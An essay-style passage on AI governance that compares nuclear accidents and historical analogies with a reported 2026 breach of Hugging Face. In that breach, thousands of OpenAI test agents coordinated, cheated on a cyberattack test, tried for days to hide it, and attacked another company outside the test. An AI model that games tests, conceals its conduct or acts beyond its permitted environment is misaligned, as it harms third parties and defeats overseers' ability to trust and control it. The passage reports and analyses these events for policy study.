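On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, melted part of a reactor core at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. After a presidential commission investigated the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its rules on operator training and emergency planning. By the end of 1979, the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and compare their safety.

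Other governments studied the Three Mile Island accident, and the United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending safety reviewers to countries that asked for them, but no treaty followed. People often blame the accident for the long halt in American reactor building, although orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

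On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted nothing to other countries until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries request and provide help.

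In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of them melted down. Only Fukushima and Chernobyl have received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, yet IAEA members responded to Fukushima with a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

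AI governance researchers have drawn on cases like these to propose five conditions under which a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement. The table applies these conditions to the three accidents.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA |
| A clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
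| Serious harm across borders | No | Yes | Little |
| Governments willing to agree | Hardly tested | Yes | Only on voluntary measures |
| A ready solution | Mainly domestic reforms | Yes, published guidelines | Yes, but disputed |
| International result | Voluntary safety reviews | Two binding conventions | Non-binding action plan |

The IAEA existed throughout, and people knew where the trouble had started in all three cases, so neither fact can explain why the results differed, though both may have been necessary. The IAEA was one of the few technical bodies that both sides in the Cold War belonged to and trusted. Without it, governments would have had to agree on a forum before they could discuss a text. It had also published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985, which it could use as a starting point.

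Even when an accident has a "clear cause", people may know only where the harm came from, and not why the accident happened. In 1986 everyone could trace the fallout to Chernobyl, but the Soviet account blamed the explosion mainly on the reactor's operators, and international experts later gave more weight to faults in its design. Governments could agree to warn each other of accidents without settling that question, but they would have needed to settle it before writing rules on how to build reactors.

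Cross-border harm fits the pattern best, but it isn't enough by itself. Covid-19 reached every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States, with no means of enforcement and with the rules for sharing pathogens still unresolved. They also disagreed bitterly about where the virus had come from. By contrast, when the ozone hole was discovered, governments already had a forum, an explanation for ozone loss and a negotiating process. There are too few cases to separate the effects of the five conditions. The conditions also overlap, since governments are more willing to agree when their own people have been harmed.

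Fukushima also came after governments had closed some of the gaps that Chernobyl exposed. They already had a treaty on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, so they had less left to agree on. Looking only at the international response can also miss strong domestic ones. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and created a new regulator, while Germany, more than 8,000 kilometres away, voted within four months to close its nuclear power stations. Germany already had a plan to do this, which its government had postponed the previous year.

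Acting quickly after Chernobyl also limited what governments addressed. The two conventions dealt with the Soviet government's silence, which had just caused widespread anger, but not with the safety of reactors. Governments did not adopt a general convention on nuclear safety until 1994.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the attack went beyond the testing environment.

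Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to conceal it. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

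On Stix and colleagues' scale of loss of control, which runs from deviation to permanent catastrophe, the breach would rank near the bottom, because people regained control and the direct harm was limited. But it was still a plausible focusing event, because it was sudden and new, and it was easy to imagine something worse. The agents had coordinated, attacked a target outside the test and tried to hide what they were doing.

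It was weaker in that few people outside the industry felt any effect. By contrast, when criminals held Colonial Pipeline's computers to ransom in 2021, the company stopped pumping fuel to much of the eastern United States and drivers queued for petrol. In 2015, hackers had cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians in a more sophisticated attack, but power returned within hours and few people elsewhere noticed.

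### What governments and companies did next

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that they cited the breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. Two days is very little time to write such a bill, so the sponsors had probably started before the disclosure, as Kingdon would expect.

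The bill might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the exemption ended once the agents reached another company's systems, but if the sponsors want the law to cover similar breaches, it would be safer to state that in the bill. The exemption makes sense for ordinary tests, since companies would run fewer of them if every bad result counted as an incident. But it also excludes incidents during testing, when developers know least about a new model.

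OpenAI said it was strengthening the protections around its training and tests. In August it also asked California to toughen SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

On 3 September five legislators from California, New York and Illinois, all lead sponsors of state AI safety laws, said that recent incidents should be "a warning shot to us all". In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with outsiders checking that each company complied. They asked for a private agreement because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see it as a substitute for legislation.

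A week later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to an Anthropic researcher's public resignation that week. OpenAI called the breach an important moment for AI safety and said it had published a detailed report on it.

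Pressure then came unexpectedly from the leaders of AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. President Trump dismissed the idea two days later as a "conspiracy". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

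Senators had put forward several proposals to regulate AI. One draft bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI, and John Kennedy of Louisiana was preparing a kill switch bill. But none of the senators promoting legislation that week could say when a vote might happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed what Congress had failed to finish, including a budget, and asked why anyone expected it to pass AI legislation.

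On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate for immediate passage of a bill to create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. The bill would have required companies to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Immediate passage needs unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he argued that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that the United States was in a race with China.

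Meanwhile Trump was having lunch with the heads of the AI companies. That day he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, and the text left open whether these promises might later become law. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the Accord as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "police yourselves". When a reporter asked why the companies deserved that trust, Trump said it was because they were "outstanding people".

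Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day, and Altman declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, told senators, "These are our warning shots". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that companies might never report many other incidents. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, warned that America could lose ground to China if it slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

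Trump's position has since shifted in more than one direction. He set up a task force on AI in early October. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*.

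European officials could already question AI companies under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes this kind of testing, which would leave much the same gap as in the American bill. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

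The table separates what people have said, what companies have promised and what the law requires.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Kind | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Proposed law | In a House committee |
| State sponsors' call for a slower pace | 3 September | Statement | No legal force |
| Hawley's investigation and hearing | 10 and 30 September | Inquiry | Creates no new duties by itself |
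| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | 29 September | Proposed law | Cruz blocked immediate passage |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Voluntary commitment | Deadlines set, no legal penalties |
| European Commission's inquiries | By mid-October | Use of existing law | Formal investigations reportedly planned |

On 3 December 2026 the White House said the companies had agreed under the Accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The Accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

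### How much of this the breach explains

More than four months after the disclosure, Congress had not passed any of these bills. California, New York and Illinois have binding rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting (compared in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but all three laws predate their sponsors' September statement. Legally, the breach has mostly given officials a reason to use or extend existing powers.

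The breach's effect on attention is much easier to see. Hawley and Van Hollen both cited the breach in their requests, and it was the main example at the September hearing. It also led directly to a lawsuit, filed on 29 September, in which a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

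The Accord is harder to attribute to the breach. By the time the companies signed it, the public had heard about several other incidents, a researcher had resigned, three chief executives had asked for a slowdown, and an election was five weeks away. The breach probably contributed to the signing, but the companies might have signed something without it. Work on some of the bills began before the breach. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, grew out of a draft that its sponsors published in June.

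Also in June, the government acted on a risk before any attack had taken place. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions later that month. The department acted on a demonstration, using its existing power over exports, and it decided much faster than Congress has been able to since July.

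The Colonial Pipeline attack led to binding rules for a similar reason. Three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. The agency already had authority over pipeline security, so it did not have to wait for a vote.

The breach was a poor candidate for a treaty under the five conditions. The cause was clear enough because OpenAI acknowledged it. But there was no AI equivalent of the IAEA that Washington and Beijing both trusted, the harm did not spread across borders as radiation had, and many American politicians thought restraint would help China. There were many possible solutions, perhaps too many. Cruz and Warner both said they wanted federal legislation but disagreed about who should enforce it and what should happen to state laws.

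Three Mile Island is the closer parallel. It too was a frightening failure with limited direct harm, and companies responded by promising to watch each other. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is often cited as a success for that approach, but Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it drew some of its strength from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could act against a company that ignored its peers. The Accord has no such regulator. If one of the six companies skips an audit, the others can complain and the president can publicly embarrass it.

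Political conditions may soon change. Lieu will join the leadership of a Democratic House in January 2027, and he wants Congress to pass his bill before then. Broadband Breakfast also reports that he would reject any federal law that stops states from going further. Cruz objected to Warner's bill over the same issue. A Democratic House will not resolve that disagreement, and Trump can veto whatever Congress passes.

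### Whether to count on warning shots

People who take AI risk seriously agree that an accident would be unwelcome in itself, but they disagree about whether governments will restrain AI without one. So they also disagree about how to divide effort between preparing for an accident and persuading leaders now.

Governments have often waited for a disaster before acting on a risk. Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill both led to legal rules that years of expert argument had not produced. Politicians sometimes say openly that they work this way. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take up the issue afterwards.

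Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers expect harmful incidents or near misses to make stricter measures politically possible. This expectation is best treated as a reason to prepare. Companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and barely address how different organisations would respond together when prevention fails, so those organisations would be discussing the most important questions for the first time during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans in advance, stating what they would do in particular scenarios and with what resources. A regulator could then find gaps in the plans before an emergency.

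This would help with a Hugging Face or a Three Mile Island, but not in Wiener's worst case, a first failure that nobody could respond to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book that argues for stopping the development of superintelligent AI. They argue that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment, and that the failures people see will come from weaker systems. Each of these failures will look easy to dismiss because it happened in a contrived test or did little harm.

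That argument depends on a large gap between systems too weak to do serious damage and systems too strong to stop. If abilities improve more gradually, there should be a period when AI systems cause large but survivable disasters. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence for this, since the agents did real harm to another company and people still regained control. But one incident cannot show how long the period will last, and AI has recently improved faster than most forecasters expected.

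Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that people had met the existing warning signs with little more than a shrug. That is no longer a fair description, because a year later an incident with no reported deaths had led to bills, an investigation, a hearing and a White House agreement. Their deeper worry, that people would respond without doing much about the main danger, has proved more accurate.

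Policymakers can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to design a virus. Companies might say that the answer is better AI for making vaccines, and that slowing down would leave everyone defenceless. Investigators might never prove that AI was involved, just as they have not settled where Covid-19 came from. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the possibility of a laboratory leak did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses. They also note that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had not carried them out. It did so because some officials had wanted to remove Iraq's government for years.

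The Iraq example supports Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs. If people with a ready plan can use a crisis for a purpose only loosely connected to it, people with a plan for controlling advanced AI could use one too, but they would have to act before advocates of other plans did. After the breach, the same facts supported a case for kill switches, strict liability, stronger state laws and staying ahead of China, and each of these already had advocates.

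Another problem is that people get used to repeated incidents, as South Koreans did with missile tests. Birkland's focusing events are rare, but AI companies had disclosed several incidents by the end of September, and the tenth will be less surprising than the first. However, a series of small events can lead to stronger rules and institutions than a single one can. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry set up INPO and the IAEA issued voluntary guidelines. After Chernobyl, governments turned the guidelines into treaties, and reactor operators around the world set up an association modelled on INPO.

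Some AI safety advocates disagree that a disaster has to come first. They say politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because a spill would not kill them. An AI catastrophe might kill everyone, including presidents and their families, so leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. The advocates also argue that most people have been unaware of AI risk rather than indifferent to it, and that concern has grown quickly as people hear more.

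The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. Before the first explosion, governments that believed an atomic bomb was possible mostly tried to build one before their enemies did. The first serious proposals for international control came after Hiroshima and failed. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, a severe near miss. Fear for their own lives may have made leaders more careful with these weapons, but it did not stop them from building tens of thousands.

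Leaders also have to believe a danger is real before they can fear it. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies told Trump that their own technology needed restraint, and at first he called it a conspiracy. His later remarks suggest that a president can change his mind without a catastrophe, though he may not stay persuaded. Anyone hoping to convince leaders directly will still need a workable proposal, largely the same one someone would need right after an accident.

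## Analogies with familiar dangers

People who want leaders to take a new danger seriously often compare it to an old one. On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed sending them. Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to South Vietnam, answered, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year they were at war with him. Everyone in the room knew this, so Lodge needed only a sentence to suggest that staying out of Vietnam could lead to a world war.

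### How an analogy works

People who study analogies call the familiar case the source and the new case the target. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, breaks Lodge's argument into four parts. Munich (A) involved Western indolence (X), and so did Vietnam (B). Munich led to a world war (Y), so Vietnam would too. Khong writes this as:

AX : BX :: AY : BY

Lodge thought he knew the first three terms and inferred the fourth. The inference works only if X caused Y in the source and would do so again in the target. If Hitler would have gone to war whatever Britain and France did, or if North Vietnam's leaders had no wish to conquer a continent, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if Lodge was right about what happened in 1938.

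Comparisons between technologies usually have more parts to match. Someone who compares AI to the atomic bomb may match computer chips with uranium, AI companies with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and a future AI agency with the IAEA. Some of these matches may be good and others bad, but speakers rarely spell them out, so listeners tend to accept or reject the comparison as a whole.

The choice of analogy also affects which policies seem natural. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Matthijs Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) gives several examples. People who call data "the new oil" treat it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and worry about which country has the most. People who compare data to sunlight want everyone to share it, and are less concerned about privacy. People who compare it to labour are more likely to think it belongs to those who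 produce it. They can all reach these different conclusions without misstating any facts about data.

### Whether analogies change decisions

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether historical analogies can influence people's choice of policy, rather than only justify a choice already made. He asked 42 political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a smaller one. One version hinted at the Second World War, with details such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another hinted at Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after President Johnson's secretary of state. These details had no bearing on which policy would work, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more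 forceful response.

Gilovich found a similar effect among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who rated invented players more highly if the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. All these samples were very small, and students filling in a questionnaire have much less information than a president. But judging players was the coaches' job, so expertise did not seem to protect them.

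Khong looked for the same influence in real decisions, using declassified documents and interviews with former officials. He found that officials used analogies in private meetings as well as in speeches, so they weren't only trying to persuade voters. He argued that three analogies could account for America's choices in Vietnam. Munich made the stakes seem enormous. Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion in 1950, suggested that intervention could succeed, but also that China might join the war if the United States went too far. This helps explain why Johnson sent ground troops but increased the pressure on North Vietnam gradually. Ball thought instead of the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and expected the Americans to fail too.

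Private use of an analogy isn't conclusive evidence that it shaped a decision, because officials also have to persuade each other, and Lodge may have thought of Munich after he had made up his mind. The same problem arises with Suez. When President Nasser of Egypt seized the canal in 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, saw him as another Hitler and joined France in attacking Egypt. President Eisenhower rejected the comparison and forced Britain and France to withdraw. The analogy may have made Eden more willing to fight, or he may have thought of Hitler because he already wanted to remove Nasser. Gilovich could separate these explanations because he chose the analogies himself. His experiment and Khong's documents are more convincing together than separately.

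### Neustadt and May's remedy

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a way to keep officials from deciding too quickly on the basis of an analogy. As Donato (2024) explains in *A Framework for Foresight*, officials list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming before they discuss what to do. When someone mentions an analogy, they write down how the two cases are alike and how they differ. May thought they should keep discussing it until they had at least three similarities and three differences.

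Neustadt had studied a case in which such a list would have been useful. In February 1976 a young soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey where more than 200 others caught the virus. Health officials thought of the 1918 pandemic. The virus seemed related to the 1918 virus, it passed from person to person, and it had killed a healthy young man. But nobody had found it spreading outside Fort Dix, only one person had died, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918.

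President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American against a feared pandemic that never happened. More than 40 million people had the injection before the government stopped the programme in December, after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

The list would have strengthened the case for making the vaccine and storing it until someone found cases elsewhere, as Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, had favoured. It would not have settled what Ford should do, since a virus that hasn't spread yet may still spread. Neustadt and May called another of their tests "Alexander's question", which is to ask what new evidence would change a current presumption.

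Donato's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers considered comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade and dropped them. They took more seriously the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order a strike. The crisis came more than twenty years before Neustadt and May published their method, so it illustrates careful reasoning but does not test the method. Still, the method takes little effort to try, and NASA's history office has condensed it into a short checklist. The points do not all matter equally, and a single difference can be enough to invalidate an analogy.

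### AI and nuclear technology

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are particularly likely to compare it with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The table lists similarities and differences on six points that matter for policy.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | What carries over |
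|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Two bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, and a large war could kill hundreds of millions of people | Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe | A reason to consider very large harms, but not the agreement that they are real |
| Dual use | Reactors and bombs use the same physics, but inspectors can check how far a country has enriched its uranium | The same model can help design medicines and poisons | The problem, but not the dividing line |
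| Materials that can be counted | Uranium and plutonium are radioactive and hard to produce in usable form | Inspectors could count advanced chips, but a trained model is a file | Control of materials, in part |
| Who builds it | Governments, at first in secret | Mostly private companies | Some rules for the civilian nuclear industry |
| Speed of spread | Nine countries in about 80 years | Anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost | The aim of limiting spread, but few of the methods |
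| Verification | Inspectors measure materials and visit declared sites | Developers can easily hide or change software | Possibly inspections of chips and data centres |

The differences most weaken proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Many works in Hatz's review discuss this idea, but most of them also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, even though its inspectors can look for physical material. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out, a country can agree not to enrich uranium and still have nuclear power, but no single ability separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that companies want their models to spread because that is how they make money. It also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI increases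 by degrees. That makes it harder for governments to agree on where to draw a line.

Advanced chips are the closest match for uranium. They are physical objects, and only a few companies can make them, so governments can control who buys them. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks this could make an AI treaty no harder to verify than what nuclear inspectors have managed before, if governments develop the methods in time. But chips emit no radiation to help inspectors find them. There is also no nuclear equivalent of publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who gets the weights can use the model without the chips needed to train it.

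Lessons about rivalry and secrecy transfer better from nuclear weapons to AI, because they depend less on the physics of the weapons. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

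Toby Ord argues that if the Manhattan Project could not keep its main ideas from Soviet spies at Los Alamos during a world war, an AI project should not expect to keep its own ideas secret. He is responding to some people's suggestion that a leading AI project could rely on secrecy to keep its lead, and so leave much of its safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can stop an organisation from thinking properly about what it is doing and can destroy the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

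Other works in the review compare AI to nuclear power stations instead of bombs, and this leads them to different policies. They recommend that developers show in advance that their risks are below an agreed limit, report accidents and near misses, and carry insurance for large disasters. These proposals don't require a treaty, and governments already apply them to other industries. The agreed limit is the weak point, because engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps will fail, but nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate how often an AI system will escape control.

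Even people who compare AI to nuclear war can disagree about which part of the analogy to use. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that AI is less like the sudden destruction of a nuclear war than like a nuclear winter, in which disruption spreads through global systems in ways that are hard to predict. Someone who accepts this will worry less about one decisive moment and more about how power grids, markets and food supplies depend on each other.

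Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful despite the differences. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence and learn from policies that failed. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. Hatz adds that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful in itself.

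This is fair, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to discredit, because every failure counts as a lesson. Hatz also included only works that drew recommendations for AI from nuclear history, and people who think the comparison is worthless are less likely to write such works. Her review is good evidence that researchers have learned something from nuclear history, but it cannot show that they would have learned less from studying something else.

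### Other comparisons and the policies they suggest

Maas found 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a toxin. He says that in some sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But he warns that people can use one to claim that a technology has features it lacks, which seems a good reason to call some analogies wrong.

People who call AI "the new electricity" expect it to spread through the whole economy. Maas notes that the comparison draws attention to industry and inequality. A government that accepts it will probably try to give everyone access and write separate rules for particular uses, as it has for wiring and appliances. Electricity also kills people, but an electrical fire normally stays in one place and a power station has no goals, so the comparison could lead policymakers to overlook AI harms that spread widely or come from systems pursuing their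 own goals.

The analogy with aviation supports stricter rules, under which regulators approve designs before use and investigate every crash. Several works in Hatz's review recommend something similar for AI. Flying became very safe this way, but it took decades and many fatal accidents. Aviation is therefore a poor model for handling a disaster that nobody survives, though it works well for the risks that Wiener would leave to trial and error.

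People who draw on climate policy usually propose a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Such a body could help officials who hear conflicting claims about AI. But climate scientists have a well-tested theory of why the planet is warming and a long series of measurements. A panel on loss of control would have much less evidence to summarise, and that evidence would be more disputed, at least at first.

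Critics of AI companies often compare them to tobacco and oil companies, as Casper and colleagues do. All of these companies know more about their products than the public does and profit from selling them. The natural remedies are disclosure rules, lawsuits and protection for whistleblowers. The comparison is a reason to doubt a company's reassurances, but it isn't evidence that the product is deadly. Researchers showed that smoking kills by studying smokers, not the tobacco companies' motives. The heads of several AI companies have also publicly asked for their industry to slow down, which doesn't fit the tobacco comparison well.

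Pandemics are an obvious comparison for software that could copy itself from one computer to another. The comparison supports early detection, quick containment and strict safety rules in laboratories, but it is imperfect because such software might plan a way around a quarantine, which a virus cannot do.

Comparing advanced AI to an invasive species takes more account of this. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released their offspring in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they multiplied into the millions and spread across northern Australia, poisoning native animals that tried to eat them. Neither the toads nor the people who brought them intended any harm. The lesson is to be very careful about releasing something that may be impossible to remove later. The closest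 entries in Maas's list are AI as an alien and AI as humanity's successor. The comparison describes a possible mechanism well, but it assumes that AI systems would spread and compete for resources by themselves, which sceptics doubt.

Lawmakers also use less alarming comparisons, often without presenting them as analogies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how existing legal categories have shaped rules for AI. If AI counts as a product, companies have to check it before they sell it. If it counts as a platform like a social network, the rules concern content and personal data. If it counts as critical infrastructure, regulators want tests and certificates. The European Union's AI Act borrows from several of these categories, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think the mixture is incoherent. They call this the "analogy trap". Their own solution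 is also an analogy. They would treat some AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, and limit their power with checks and balances like those in a constitution.

A poor comparison does more damage once it is written into law. Maas cites American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed threshold even though computers were improving rapidly. AI thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness.

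### The comparisons sceptics use

Some sceptics have their own analogies, calling language models "stochastic parrots" or "autocomplete on steroids". According to Maas, these phrases emphasise mimicry and fundamental limits. They imply that a system which only repeats patterns won't become dangerous in the way that others fear. The claim that AI only repeats patterns has become harder to believe now that it can solve research-level problems in mathematics, although this doesn't prove that a system has goals.

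Another group compares fear of AI to past panics. In September 2026, Lind argued in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, were adequate for AI, and that rushed regulation was bad regulation. Lind thinks governments should treat AI as a tool and regulate its uses in medicine, commerce and defence separately. The comparison with Covid-19 supports only part of this. Governments rushed out some bad rules in 2020, but the disease killed millions of people. The swine flu of 1976 would be a better example of a false alarm.

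A more general argument is that people have always managed to adapt. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) looks at events including the invention of printing, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, and finds that societies absorbed all of them. But the Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe, so a society can "absorb" something that most governments would do almost anything to prevent. Such a list could also never include human extinction, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave about the Earth's survival. Makrehchi does not rely on the list alone, and although he expects most effects of AI to be governable, he accepts some risk of much worse outcomes.

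### Experiments on metaphors for AI

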